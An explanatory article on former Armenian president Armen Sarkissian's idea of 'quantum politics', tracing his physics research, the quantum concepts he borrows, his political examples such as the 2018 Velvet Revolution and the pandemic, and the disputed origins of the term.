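# Armen Sarkissian's idea of "quantum politics" and its origins in physics

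## What physics did Sarkissian study, and what do "classical" and "quantum" mean?

Armen Sarkissian (born 1953) is an Armenian theoretical physicist, diplomat and businessman who served as prime minister of Armenia from 1996 to 1997 and as its president from 2018 to 2022. He uses "quantum politics" to mean politics that is uncertain, highly connected and easily changed by individuals. He contrasts it with an older, predictable kind of politics run by parties and institutions. The contrast comes from physics, where quantum mechanics replaced Newton's mechanics as the theory of atoms in the early 20th century.

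### A career in gravitation

Sarkissian studied physics at Yerevan State University, in what was then Soviet Armenia, graduating in 1976 and finishing his postgraduate work in 1978. Biographies disagree about his rank in those years. The President of Armenia's official biography, *The fourth President of the Republic of Armenia*, states that he received the degree of Doctor of Science in 1978 and was Professor of Physics from 1976 to 1990. *Armen Sarkissian*, a profile on the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, gives him the lower Soviet degree of Candidate of Sciences, roughly a PhD, and lists him as an assistant in the physics department from 1979 to 1984. The second account seems more plausible, because a university is unlikely to make someone a professor in the year of his first degree, and "Doctor of Science" may be a loose translation.

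Sarkissian's documented field is gravitation. Some press accounts call him a quantum physicist, but the news agency PanARMENIAN.Net called him an astrophysicist in *Tetris-Wordtris co-creator nommed for Armenia president's post* (2018), which is more accurate. *Duty and Destiny*, a 2025 profile in the magazine of the Armenian General Benevolent Union (AGBU), a charity on whose board he has sat, describes his early research as work on relativity and gravitation. Papers by an A. V. Sarkissian of Yerevan closely fit that description.

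Most of them concern a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity. In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of a single "metric", the mathematical rule that gives the distances and times between events. In 1973 Nathan Rosen, a physicist in Israel who had once worked with Einstein, proposed a "bimetric" theory with two such rules, one curved and one a flat background. The Yerevan group worked out what very dense stars would be like under Rosen's theory. In *Configurations of degenerate masses in the bimetric theory of gravitation*, Saakyan, Sarkisyan and colleagues (1979) calculated that such a star could reach 16.28 times the mass of the Sun, 10.5 times the limit in Einstein's theory, and could stay stable at central densities about a thousand times higher. In *Slowly rotating superdense configurations in Rosen's bimetric theory of gravitation*, Chubarian and Sarkissian (1984) extended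 the calculation to spinning stars and concluded that two earlier researchers had got the equations wrong.

*On the singularity in Rosen's bimetric theory of gravitation* (Sarkissian, Avakian and Karapetian, 1985) showed that Rosen's equations, like Einstein's, have a Schwarzschild-type singularity, a radius around a mass at which the solution breaks down. The series continued until at least 1987, when *On a problem in the bimetric theory of gravitation* (Avakyan, Sarkissian and Chubaryan) presented a shortcut for computing a simple class of spherical bodies.

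The evidence that this A. V. Sarkissian is the later president is strong but circumstantial. The initials match Armen Vardanovich, the university is the same, and Sarkissian told AGBU that KGB officers once questioned him about letters from Rosen. "They thought these were spy letters, but they were just physics papers," he said. A biography from the EastWest Institute, a think tank he later co-chaired, credits him with more than 50 articles on theoretical physics and computer modelling but does not give their titles.

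Sarkissian spent 1984 and 1985 at the University of Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy. According to AGBU, the Soviet government refused him permission to travel six times before he was able to leave, with an invitation from the astrophysicist Martin Rees, later Astronomer Royal, and personal guarantees from his mentors. His family had to stay behind. The Spectator's *Can Armen Sarkissian fix Armenia?* (2022) reports that he travelled on an exchange programme, which is compatible with an invitation from Rees. Newspaper profiles often add that he did research "alongside" Stephen Hawking, but AGBU describes Hawking only as one of his Cambridge friends, and Hawking is not a co-author of any of the papers above.

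Back in Yerevan, he was also interested in computer modelling, and he founded a unit at the university to model complex systems, which have many interacting parts and whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from those parts. The video game Wordtris, a relative of Tetris in which the falling blocks are letters, grew out of this work. According to Armenpress' *Potential presidential candidate Armen Sarkissian presents story behind creating TETRIS-WORDTRIS*, he told reporters that the Chernobyl disaster had shown the danger of training power station staff on a real plant, and that his group was asked to model one on a computer. The model also suited other fields, including biology and the social sciences, and Wordtris began as a simplified version of it. He made the game with Sergey Utkin, Vyacheslav Tsoy and Ara Shahazyan.

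Armenia's independence in 1991 ended Sarkissian's scientific career. President Levon Ter-Petrosyan asked him to open an embassy in London, and Sarkissian, who called himself "a zero diplomat", agreed. He had hoped to continue his physics alongside diplomacy. "Being a research physicist is like being a concert pianist," he said in the Financial Times' *The moment you stop learning, you die* (2019), explaining that the skill is lost without daily practice.

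Sources disagree about which Lenin award Sarkissian received in the Soviet years. AGBU reports that he earned "Lenin stipends" at Yerevan State University. The Financial Times reported in its interview with him that he won the "Lenin prize", and the newspaper's innovation editor, Thornhill (2020), repeated this in *Startups can re-invent the post-pandemic world, says Armenian president*. A Lenin stipend was a scholarship for outstanding students, while the Lenin Prize was among the highest awards in the Soviet Union. From 1967 the state gave only about 30 of these prizes every second year, across science, technology and the arts. The awards section of Sarkissian's President of Armenia biography has three entries, from 1997, 2008 and 2017, and none is a Lenin award, although the same website reproduced both newspaper pieces. The award may also have been confused with the Lenin Komsomol prize,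 a youth award whose Armenian version his co-author Edward Chubaryan won in 1970. The stipend is far more plausible for a gifted student, and the prize is best treated as unconfirmed.

### Classical mechanics and its failure for atoms

In Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Former Armenian President Armen Sarkissian says nations must adapt*, Sarkissian said of today's world, "It is not classical anymore. It is quantum." In *President Armen Sarkissian*, a 2019 interview with the business magazine CFI.co, he called quantum "a method of thinking and logic"; he does not mean that quantum mechanics applies directly to society. He contrasted Newton's predictable world with a quantum one that is "uncertain, yet interconnected, and changes depending on the vantage point of the observer". Each part of that description corresponds to a concept that physicists define exactly.

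Isaac Newton's laws of motion (1687) relate the forces on a body to the change in its velocity. Anyone who knows where a body is, how fast it is moving and what forces act on it can calculate where it will be at any later time. Ignoring air resistance, a stone dropped from a tower 20 metres high is at a height of 20 − 4.9*t*² metres after *t* seconds, so it always lands after 2.02 seconds. Such a theory is deterministic, meaning that the exact present state of things fixes everything that follows. Pierre-Simon Laplace generalised this idea in 1814, writing that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle at one instant.

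Physicists also use "classical" for later theories with the same property, including Einstein's general relativity and Rosen's alternative to it. In that sense, Sarkissian's research was mostly classical physics. It also used quantum mechanics, because the pressure that holds up the crushed matter of a dead star is a quantum effect.

Between 1900 and 1927, physicists found that the classical picture failed for light and atoms. Classical physics implied that a hot object would give off an infinite amount of energy at short wavelengths. Max Planck obtained the right answer in 1900 by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets, or quanta, of size *E* = *hf*, where *f* is the frequency of the light and *h* is a very small constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In 1905 Einstein argued that light itself comes in such packets. Classical physics also could not explain why atoms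 are stable. Ernest Rutherford had concluded by 1911 that electrons surround a small, heavy nucleus, but an orbiting electron that obeyed classical physics would radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus in about a hundred-billionth of a second.

In 1913 Niels Bohr got around the problem by assuming that the electron in hydrogen can have only certain energies. This accounted for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off, though Bohr could not say why the rule held. Werner Heisenberg in 1925 and Erwin Schrödinger in 1926 developed quantum mechanics, a full theory from which the permitted energies follow. Newton's laws remain an extremely good approximation for stones, planets and most other large things.

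### Chance, uncertainty, measurement and entanglement

Quantum mechanics generally gives probabilities where Newton's laws give a single outcome. Light is a simple example. A photon, one quantum of light, can be polarised, which means roughly that it vibrates in a particular direction. If a vertically polarised photon hits a polarising filter tilted at an angle *θ* from the vertical, it passes through with probability cos²*θ*, which is exactly three quarters at 30 degrees. The theory does not determine whether a particular photon will pass, but it does give a definite probability. Of a million such photons at 30 degrees, about 750,000 get through, give or take a few hundred.

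The uncertainty principle, which Heisenberg put forward in 1927, limits how sharply certain pairs of quantities can be defined at the same time. For position *x* and momentum *p* (mass times velocity), the modern form is Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ *h*/4π, where Δ is the spread in results across identically prepared particles. An electron in an atom is confined to about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, so its velocity must have a spread of at least about 580 kilometres per second. For a one-gram marble located to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the minimum spread is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ metres per second, which is far too small to notice. Better instruments could not reduce the electron's minimum spread, because no quantum state has both a sharp position and a sharp momentum. Sarkissian told the Financial Times that this principle "could be used to describe events that are happening in social life".

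His phrase about the observer alludes to measurement. In quantum physics, a measurement is an interaction that yields one definite result and in general changes the state of the thing measured. Polarising filters show this too. A vertically polarised photon never passes a horizontal filter. But if a filter at 45 degrees is placed in front of the horizontal one, half the photons pass it and come out polarised at 45 degrees, with no trace of their vertical polarisation. Half of those then pass the horizontal filter, so a quarter of the light gets through. The "observer" can be a filter or a detector, so no one has to be watching, and opinions and expectations play no part in the result.

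Entanglement is the quantum form of interconnection. Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, the same Rosen who corresponded with Sarkissian, drew attention to it in 1935 in a paper arguing that quantum mechanics must be incomplete. Certain light sources emit photons in entangled pairs. If each photon in a pair meets a filter set at the same angle, both always pass or both always stop, though either one alone passes only half the time. This is no stranger than two halves of a torn banknote in separate envelopes. The strangeness appears when the filters stand at different angles. Quantum theory then predicts that the photons disagree with probability sin²*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the filters, so 25 per cent at 30 degrees and 75 per cent at 60.

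If each photon's results had been fixed from the start, as with the banknote, turning one filter by 30 degrees would make a quarter of the pairs disagree. Turning the other by 30 degrees the opposite way could add at most another quarter, so the disagreement at 60 degrees could not exceed 50 per cent. John Bell proved the first theorem of this type in 1964, and experiments since the 1970s have supported quantum theory. However, the link cannot be used to send a message, because each experimenter sees a random half of the photons pass whatever happens at the far filter. The pattern appears only when the two compare their lists by ordinary means.

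### Linear equations and chaos

CFI.co, summarising Sarkissian, described politics in the age of social media as "no longer a linear pursuit". In the technical sense used in physics, however, quantum mechanics is linear. Schrödinger's equation, which governs how a quantum state changes between measurements, is linear: if two waves are solutions, so is their sum. When an electron meets a screen with two slits, the wave beyond the screen is the sum of the waves from each slit. Because the equation also keeps the total probability at 100 per cent, a small difference between two starting states does not grow. If two states overlap by 99 per cent at the outset and evolve under the same equation, they still overlap by 99 per cent until a measurement introduces an element of chance.

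Classical systems, by contrast, can be non-linear, with effects out of proportion to their causes. Newton's equations of gravity, for example, have a simple solution for two bodies, such as a planet and its star: an ellipse. No comparable general formula exists for three bodies. Around 1890 Henri Poincaré discovered that a tiny change in how three bodies start out can send them on entirely different paths, behaviour now known as chaos. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in predicting the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years, even though the planets obey deterministic laws. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after a hundred million.

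## What does Sarkissian mean by "quantum politics"?

Sarkissian (2020), in *We need an era of quantum politics*, an essay for the Financial Times, called his concept "simply a new way to understand how politics has changed". He wrote that organised forms of connection mattered in the classical world of the 20th century and before. He had earlier told the newspaper that these forms included tribes, nations, religions, ideologies and parties. In the quantum world, he wrote, change is faster, harder to predict and sometimes random. He considers the shift incomplete, and in a talk that his office summarised in *President Armen Sarkissian attended Munich Security Conference* (2020), he described the present as "half-classical and half-quantum".

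### The argument from the history of physics

Sarkissian's main argument is an analogy with the crisis in physics between 1900 and 1927. He put it most briefly in a speech at the 2021 United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, printed in Armenpress' *COP26*. He said that Einstein, Planck and Heisenberg realised that the classical laws did not apply to atoms, and that understanding atoms meant changing "your philosophy, your logic, even your common sense". He thinks politicians now face the same problem with sudden revolutions, epidemics and financial crises, and will keep failing until they change how they think.

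Atoms had always obeyed quantum mechanics, and only physicists' ideas about them changed, but Sarkissian holds that society itself has changed. Newsinfo.am reported that he said at the Technion, an Israeli technical university, that scientists had discovered a century ago that nature is quantum, and that "human behavior today is a quantum behavior". He attributes this change mainly to the internet and the smartphone. At Davos he also mentioned population growth, according to the Office of the President of Armenia's *President Armen Sarkissian as a keynote speaker* (2020).

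### Particles, connections and probabilities

The "quantum" in quantum politics is a person. "By the quantum, I mean the individual particle," Sarkissian told the Financial Times, adding that the web is what makes this particle powerful. The comparison rests on smallness, since a single photon carries very little energy. He says each person now leads a material life and a virtual one. At a German technology festival, which his office covered in *President Armen Sarkissian in Ada Lovelace festival* (2021), he called the virtual life "absolutely quantum in the sense that it travels at the speed of light". Here "quantum" means little more than "fast". Physicists would not call that speed a quantum property, since it follows from James Clerk Maxwell's classical theory of electricity and magnetism.

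The second claim is that connection gives local events distant and disproportionate effects. In a speech at the University of Bologna, which his office published as *We are at a turning point in our history* (2021), he dated this change to the early 2000s, when small local events began to have "increasingly asymmetric outcomes". He said in Munich that terrorists no longer need a party, a religious group or a territory. The closest physical concept is entanglement. *The theory of quantum politics*, an announcement of one of his talks by the British festival HowTheLightGetsIn, comes near to it with the phrase "necessarily connected across space". But people on a network send each other messages, which entangled particles cannot do, and the disproportionate effects are closer to classical chaos.

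Armenpress' *‘Artificial Intelligence will be crucial’* reports that Sarkissian, in a seminar at Armenia's National Academy of Sciences, compared the connected world to a body full of nerve fibres and said that a little artificial intelligence might turn it into "a conscious being". He immediately called this an artistic description.

Sarkissian wrote in his 2020 essay that if people think of the world as quantum, they can find the logic behind events and predict them with "some degree of probability". He explained the idea more fully in 2025 in UCLA's *The 2024-25 Bernard Brodie Distinguished Lecture on the Conditions of Peace*. Individuals make their own decisions, he said, but a million of them "start behaving like a body", and such bodies follow rules. Photons at a tilted filter are similar, but physicists have a formula for the share that will pass. Sarkissian's essay gives no such formula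 for politics, and at UCLA he referred his audience to his next book for more.

### Observers, leaders and daily votes

Sarkissian's counterpart to measurement is the personal news feed. Facebook, Google and other platforms show each user a different selection of reports, so two people can get different versions of the same event. "Thus, the act of observing changes reality," he told CFI.co. In physics the measuring device acts directly on the particle, whereas in politics the effect depends on readers believing a version of events and then acting on it. Someone can also plant that version. At UCLA he imagined a wrongdoer who employs 1,000 young people, each with 50 false names, until 50,000 posts have turned an untruth into the truth.

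Some leaders, he said, "intuitively grasp this concept and bypass the established media", offering millions of followers their own version of reality. CFI.co applied the remark to Donald Trump. The Financial Times had made the same connection a few months earlier, according to Panorama.am's *The Financial Times discusses the essence of “quantum politics” with Armenia’s president* (2018). The newspaper suggested that Trump, who then had 54.7 million Twitter followers, might be one of the first leaders to understand quantum politics, though not as well as Sarkissian. In his 2019 interview with the paper, Sarkissian gave the example of Emmanuel Macron, who won the French presidency in 2017 by unconventional means and then became a victim of quantum politics himself when the *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests") organised online and took to the streets.

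Sarkissian says parties are giving way to "popular movements that coalesce and dissipate quickly". The analogy with physics is looser here. In Munich he pointed out that quantum mechanics describes how particles form groups, such as atoms and molecules, as well as how they behave individually. He also says elections are becoming less important, because citizens now vote "at least five times a day through Facebook" instead of once every five years.

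At UCLA he illustrated this with Britain's change of prime ministers without a general election and with Facebook attacks on Boris Johnson over drinking during the Covid-19 lockdowns. He admitted that he was simplifying. Johnson fell in 2022 because his own party's ministers and members of parliament withdrew their support, so public anger still depended on a party to remove him.

Sarkissian gave a better example in his Munich talk, which also shows why a comment is a poor substitute for a vote. Armenians in California come home from work, open Facebook and advise the government in Yerevan on taxes. Ministers receive thousands of such comments. Most come from fake accounts, and many of the real authors will never pay the taxes they comment on because they pay theirs in the United States. Some of the ideas are "fantastic", he said, but a government has to work out who its constituents are.

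### The Velvet Revolution

Sarkissian's main example is the revolution in Armenia that took place as he became president. Serzh Sargsyan, president for the previous ten years, had changed the constitution to strengthen the office of prime minister, and in April 2018 he took that office himself. CFI.co reports that the opposition politician Nikol Pashinyan walked for 14 days from Gyumri, Armenia's second city, to Yerevan. He set out almost alone, but thousands had joined him by the time he arrived on 13 April. Protesters occupied squares and blocked traffic in the capital. The authorities arrested Pashinyan and released him the next day, and Sargsyan resigned a few hours later. Nobody had been killed by the time parliament made Pashinyan prime minister on 8 May.

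In a speech in Abu Dhabi, reported in Armenpress' *‘Swift revolutions will take place also in our daily life’*, Sarkissian said that the movement began with five people, grew to 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and had hundreds of thousands taking part within two weeks. Growing from five people to 200,000 in 14 days means doubling about every 22 hours. He probably understated the time, since Sargsyan resigned on 23 April, more than three weeks after Pashinyan started walking. Even over that longer period, the crowd would have had to double about every day and a half.

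Sarkissian said that no political force had organised the protest and called it a "Facebook" revolution. Anyone who wanted to close a street could post a message, and strangers would come and close it. "There was no hierarchy processing and dispatching orders," he told CFI.co. He called the protest a "stochastic" system, meaning one governed by chance, and said it still delivered what was needed. The diaspora also joined in. Armenians in California could watch events in Yerevan and react to them, which he described to the Financial Times as "another example of a new quantum quality".

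He also compared the revolution to a thermonuclear reaction. At the Crans Montana Forum in Geneva in October 2018, he spoke of a "critical mass" of people who opposed corruption and injustice and whose patience had reached a critical point. In Munich he added that such a revolution needs no ideology, only "particles charged with great energy" that start a chain reaction.

Strictly speaking, this describes nuclear fission. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three new neutrons usually fly out and may split other nuclei. In a critical mass, each split leads on average to exactly one more. In a larger mass, the number of splits grows exponentially. A thermonuclear reaction is fusion, in which light nuclei join at very high temperatures, and it does not depend on this kind of critical mass. The comparison still fits a protest, because a crowd grows exponentially as long as each newcomer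 brings in more than one other person.

Sarkissian's description of a revolution without organisation fits the way people filled the streets better than the way power changed hands. Pashinyan was a member of parliament with a party behind him, and he led the protests in person. Against the advice of aides who thought the idea "mad", Sarkissian walked into the crowd in Republic Square to talk to Pashinyan. He then went back and forth between the two sides while consulting Russian, American and European representatives.

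The Financial Times asked Sarkissian whether something similar had happened in Russia in October 1917, long before the internet. He agreed, but said that such events used to happen once every 80 years and can now happen every year. His answer makes the claim more modest, since it implies that the internet made an old kind of revolution more frequent rather than creating a new kind.

### The pandemic

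Epidemics were already one of his examples before Covid-19. In Geneva in 2018, he said that an outbreak might start in Hong Kong and the next victim would be in Argentina rather than neighbouring China. In January 2019, he told the National Academy of Sciences that two hundred years ago a pandemic that began in China would have taken years to reach Europe. The history of cholera supports him, since it spread out of Bengal in 1817 and reached Britain only in 1831. He said that global risks of this sort have a quantum nature "first and foremost due to its speed". An infected airline passenger does travel through the space in between, but too fast for the disease to spread from neighbour to neighbour on the way.

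When Sarkissian spoke in Munich in February 2020, the coronavirus epidemic was still mainly confined to China. He said the world was lucky that the incubation period was only 14 days. If it had been a month or two, he argued, travellers could have carried the virus everywhere before anyone noticed, and the result would have been "totally quantum". He called banning Chinese visitors from Europe a classical solution. He also took fairly classical precautions himself. The presidential palace in Yerevan introduced strict rules that month, and he later limited offices to one employee each and asked staff in neighbouring rooms to talk over Skype.

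Sarkissian told Thornhill that the pandemic's worldwide spread was "not the cause but rather a result" of deeper changes, whereas many politicians said the pandemic had begun a new era. In Bologna he argued that the same outbreak thirty or forty years earlier would never have reached such a scale. This claim is difficult to test, and the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people before passenger aviation existed. The evidence supports his view more strongly on how fast a pandemic spreads than on how many people it kills.

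Sarkissian acknowledged that the pandemic was speeding up the change that had produced it, but he thought governments would be wrong to treat it as an accident that would never happen again. In an online talk, which his office described in *President Armen Sarkissian participated at the webinar* (2020), he warned that the next virus might be a computer virus or a global hacking attack, and that everything would stop again.

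### How literally does he mean it?

Sarkissian has explained "quantum politics" in different ways. In Geneva in 2018 he denied that he wanted "to apply laws of quantum mechanics to human societies". He said he used the word only to show that old methods were failing and that people needed new ones. In Munich in 2020 he said that he used "quantum politics" in "its figurative meaning". But later in the same talk he noted that quantum mechanics explains atoms and molecules as well as single particles, and asked why it could not explain human society, adding, "I believe, it can." NEWS.am quotes him as saying that real life "proves my theory" that the behaviour of interconnected particles explains many things in life.

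By 2021 Sarkissian had told an audience in Bologna to read the term "both as a metaphor and as an actual change". He then explained that people used to rely on classical mechanics alone but increasingly rely on devices based on quantum mechanics. This is true, since transistors and lasers came out of quantum theory. At UCLA he said, "Our power is based on quantum physics as well." But a phone that depends on quantum mechanics does not make its owner's opinions follow quantum laws, so this literal claim adds little to the political one.

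In his UCLA lecture, Sarkissian also argued, more boldly, that because humans are part of nature, the laws that govern particles and those that govern people "should not be very different". He mentioned statistical physics, the study of how large numbers of particles behave together, which applies to classical particles as well as quantum ones. He may therefore mean only that crowds show regular patterns. His 2018 denial is compatible with the Bologna statement if the "actual change" is technological, but it is harder to reconcile with what he said in Munich.

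### What follows for government

Sarkissian said in Bologna that technology is developing "far beyond any regulation or any state oversight", while institutions still work on classical lines. For example, an Armenian in California can comment on a tax in Yerevan without being subject to a law that applies only within Armenia's borders. In Munich he said that states must define rules for the virtual world before they can think about applying them. He had some ideas but would not present them, because they "might seem ridiculous even to politicians".

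Sarkissian has been more specific about debt. As an example of thinking outside old patterns, he proposed that Armenia plant trees instead of repaying part of its foreign debt, and in Glasgow he presented this as a "Debt-for-Climate Swap". The idea is practical but not new, since Bolivia agreed in 1987 to protect a stretch of forest in exchange for the cancellation of some of its debt.

Sarkissian also has little faith in long-range plans. He told CFI.co that as a Soviet scientist he thought the Soviet Union would take a hundred years or so to collapse, "and then it was over, just like that". The magazine concluded that governments should "stop planning things", which goes further than his own words. In the same interview he asked for an economic plan, and for laws and taxes that businesses could count on for five or ten years.

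At the Ada Lovelace Festival, Sarkissian said politics will follow the example of chess, where champions now train with computers but still play the game themselves. "People will make decisions, but artificial intelligence will help them," he said.

If nobody can see far ahead, adapting quickly matters more, and Sarkissian believes small states are better at it. In *The Small States Club*, Sarkissian (2023) argues that insecurity gives them an instinct for survival. He told Thornhill that a seventh of Singapore's government task force was already working from home before Covid-19, which helped it carry on through the crisis. Being small is not enough, however. At UCLA he contrasted Qatar with Turkmenistan, which he said has as much gas but far less success. He wants about 20 "small, smart" states to form a club called the S20, a counterpart to the G20 group of large economies but not a military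 or economic alliance. He also said that small states need not be weak in war, because even a small country could afford a million drones with artificial intelligence.

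## When did the idea first appear, and how has it developed?

Sarkissian has said he was already speaking about quantum politics in the early 2000s. The earliest known record linking him to the phrase is a Panorama.am report from 29 September 2018, less than six months after he became president, about a Financial Times article that compared him with Donald Trump.

### Conflicting accounts of the origin

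The early date comes from Sarkissian's speech in Bologna in October 2021. In the text that the Office of the President of Armenia published, he said he had begun describing the phenomenon at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, and on "other platforms". He said he already called it quantum politics then and used to start each talk by explaining the term.

At UCLA in May 2025, Sarkissian gave a looser date, saying he had started work on the idea at least 15 years before, in about 2010 or earlier. He had tested it in long conversations with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, whom he compared to Newton as the great figure of "classical diplomacy". In his 2020 essay, he mentioned more than a decade of philosophical discussions with his younger son, Hayk, but did not say when they began discussing quantum politics.

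Thierry Malleret, who organises the yearly Summit of Minds conference in Chamonix, in the French Alps, remembers the idea appearing later. He told Newsinfo.am that Sarkissian "came up with the concept" at the summit in September 2018 and that the Financial Times published an article about it immediately. Armenpress seems to have run the same interview on 24 May 2019 as *Armenia is small country with global footprint in the rapidly changing world*.

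The dates fit Malleret's account. Sarkissian gave the keynote speech in Chamonix on 22 September. The Financial Times article, which started from the laughter that greeted Trump at the United Nations three days later, was published by 29 September. The official report of the speech, the Office of the President of Armenia's *President Armen Sarkissian participated at the Summit of Minds* (2018), does not use the word "quantum". But it gives the keynote only one sentence, about his "viewpoint and approaches", so the omission proves little.

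Malleret is also a good witness because he had known Sarkissian for many years and had earlier set up the World Economic Forum's Global Risk Network. If Sarkissian had been lecturing on quantum politics at the Forum in the 2000s, Malleret would probably have heard the term before 2018. The Forum's author page for Sarkissian, written after 2011, confirms that he was active there as the first chairman of its council on energy security, and lists his expertise as state-building and the transition to free markets.

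Sarkissian may still have used the phrase in the early 2000s, since many Forum sessions are private and people can use a phrase for years before anyone prints it. But no dated use by him from before September 2018 is known, and only his own word supports the earlier date. Perhaps he had long compared crowds with particles and found the name, or first used it prominently, in Chamonix.

### Earlier uses of the phrase

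Sarkissian did not coin the term "quantum politics", but the Indian magazine The Week credited him with it in *Era of quantum politics* (2018), which counted Brexit and Trump's election among its examples. Malleret and Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, also credited him with it in their book *COVID-19: The Great Reset* (2020), in a passage that Kocharyan quotes in *Armenian president's brainchild theory addressed in “first policy book” on COVID-19 global crisis*.

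The American political scientist Theodore Becker edited *Quantum Politics: Applying Quantum Theory to Political Phenomena* in 1991. Becker and his colleague Christa Slaton held that American institutions rested on a Newtonian picture of the world that physics had superseded, which is close to Sarkissian's argument. They also experimented with more frequent voting. In their "Televotes", which began in Hawaii in 1978, randomly chosen citizens received information about a public issue, had time to discuss it and then voted by telephone. Slaton's 1992 book on the method is subtitled *Expanding Citizen Participation in the Quantum Age*.

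George Shultz, a former US secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, spoke of "quantum diplomacy" in 1997. He said that in physics, measuring part of a system disturbs it, and that television cameras do the same to a crisis they film. Sarkissian makes the same comparison when he says that "the act of observing changes reality", but he applies it to news feeds instead of cameras.

The comparison between politics and the new physics is older still. In December 1927, the year Heisenberg published his uncertainty principle, William Bennett Munro attacked what he called the "atomic theory of politics" in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. This was the assumption that all citizens have equal weight. He thought students of government should learn from physicists, who had given up the idea of the simple, solid atom.

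Journalists had also used the phrase, mostly for jokes. The physicist Orzel (2011) wrote in *Quantum Politics* about a Canberra Times article that likened politicians to quantum objects because they seem to hold contradictory positions at once. Quartz connected Trump with quantum physics in 2016, two years before the Financial Times did.

Scholars had also done more serious work. *When quantum mechanics and international relations collide*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in 2015, described the Q Symposium, a series of meetings at the University of Sydney where scholars discussed what quantum ideas might offer the study of war and diplomacy. Sarkissian may have known some of this work, but there is no evidence that he borrowed from it, and a physicist who goes into politics could easily think of the phrase "quantum politics" on his own.

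### From popular movements to global risks

In the Financial Times article of September 2018, quantum politics was mainly about how people mobilise. Sarkissian called the Armenian demonstrators "arbitrary soldiers". Four weeks later, at the Crans Montana Forum in Geneva, he widened the subject to "quantum risks, quantum security and quantum politics". The interview that CFI.co published in February 2019 belongs to the same stage, because the magazine met him in Geneva and several sentences are identical to ones in his speech there.

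In Geneva he gave a political cause for the change as well as a technical one, though he later mentioned the political cause less often. According to the text from the Office of the President of Armenia, he said that industrialisation had produced capitalism and also a demand for equality, in the form of socialism. Today, he said, that demand comes from civil society, where the voices of individual citizens count, and "because of that the entire world is becoming more and more quantum".

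In January 2019 he focused on risk, telling delegates in Abu Dhabi, "If the risks are quantum, their solutions must also be quantum," as Armenpress reported. He also rejected the view that globalisation had stopped, saying it had become a "micro-process" carried on through ties between people, whereas its earlier phase had depended on large institutions.

Eleven days later he presented his work on risk at Armenia's National Academy of Sciences. He said he had been working on this theory "for years", according to the Office of the President of Armenia's official account, *President Armen Sarkissian made a statement at the scientific seminar* (2019). Armenpress reported that he wanted to assess risks with methods from physics, chemistry and biology, which he considered more adaptable, but he did not say which methods.

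At the Academy he also spoke of two "quantum revolutions" in industry. The first had produced the laser and the transistor, and the second would bring new kinds of laser for farming, water management and climate research. He was using "quantum" in its ordinary scientific sense here, and in later talks he often moved between that sense and his looser one without a clear break.

The idea also had a practical result that year. Malleret said his conversation with Sarkissian in Chamonix led to the decision to hold a Summit of Minds in the Armenian town of Dilijan. It was the first one outside France.

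Sarkissian brought economics into the argument at Davos in January 2020, on a panel about inequality with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. *President Armen Sarkissian as a keynote speaker participated* (Office of the President of Armenia, 2020) describes his proposal to exchange debt for trees. In the example, a small country owes 500 million dollars and a large one wants to invest a billion in the climate. The small country spends part of what it owes on planting trees, the large one counts that money as green investment, and the small country can then borrow again.

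He added that new technology gives small countries an opportunity because everyone starts "from the same point", an idea that became central to his later work. He also told the panel that scientists still needed to understand how quantum politics works, and called this "a marvelous task".

The following month, Sarkissian gave the keynote speech at a Munich Security Conference discussion on quantum politics. According to the Office of the President of Armenia's *President Armen Sarkissian spoke as a keynote speaker at the discussions* (2020), the audience included Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who coined the term "soft power" for a country's ability to attract others without force or payment. Sarkissian spoke more about government in Munich than he had before.

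### The "quantum world"

Sarkissian reached a much larger audience during the pandemic, with an essay published in the Financial Times on 29 August 2020. Alec Russell, an editor at the paper, had invited him to write it months earlier. Sarkissian sent it in June, so he wrote it during the first wave of infections. Much of the essay is a diary of his working day, with Bach and apricots in the morning and a book on quantum biology in the evening. Only a few paragraphs discuss the theory, but they extend it beyond politics. Sarkissian wrote that he wanted a "quantum world" framework that readers could apply in their own fields, and he named education, food supply and climate policy as areas to reform.

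In a speech in Bologna in 2021, Sarkissian said that business, politics and entertainment were merging, and that people now waited for daily "episodes" of political debate as if it were a television series. He described technology and the human species as two parallel evolutions that influence each other. Much of the speech consisted of questions, such as why it is so hard to plan more than a year ahead and why societies are more divided than before. His general answer was that "the properties of quantum mechanics" increasingly shape the world. He had worded the idea much more cautiously in Geneva three years earlier.

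That December he spoke online to the Ada Lovelace Festival in Germany, whose theme that year was also "Quantum World". Aravot's *We must understand that we are entering a completely different era* (2021) quotes him saying that quantum computing "will completely change our lives". He called the present an "R-evolution", short for rapid evolution. The term reflected his older disagreement with the popular idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution. In 2019 he had told the Academy that industry was changing continuously and too fast to divide into numbered revolutions.

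### From individuals to small states

Since resigning as president in January 2022, Sarkissian has mostly used the idea to explain why small states can succeed. On 25 May 2024 he spoke on "The Theory of Quantum Politics" at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival in Hay-on-Wye. The organisers advertised it as his "new theory", although he had discussed it in Chamonix almost six years earlier.

His UCLA lecture a year later was about small states, with quantum politics as the background. He told the audience that he had introduced "smart power" into the theory to join Nye's soft power with hard power, meaning force and economic pressure. He said Nye had telephoned from Japan to suggest that smart power must be a "Sarkissian Boson", after the Higgs boson. But Nye wrote in 2009 that he had developed "smart power" himself in 2003. The American writer Suzanne Nossel published an article under that title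 in 2004, so Sarkissian did not introduce the term, though he may have given it a new use.

The latest known statement of the idea is Sarkissian's interview with Fox 11 Los Angeles. It is undated, but he gave it around the time of a health conference at UCLA, which took place in late February 2026, according to UCLA Global's *A global conversation on the future of healthcare* (2026). He said in the interview that international institutions had lost much of their authority and that nations should adjust "instead of pretending the old system will save us".

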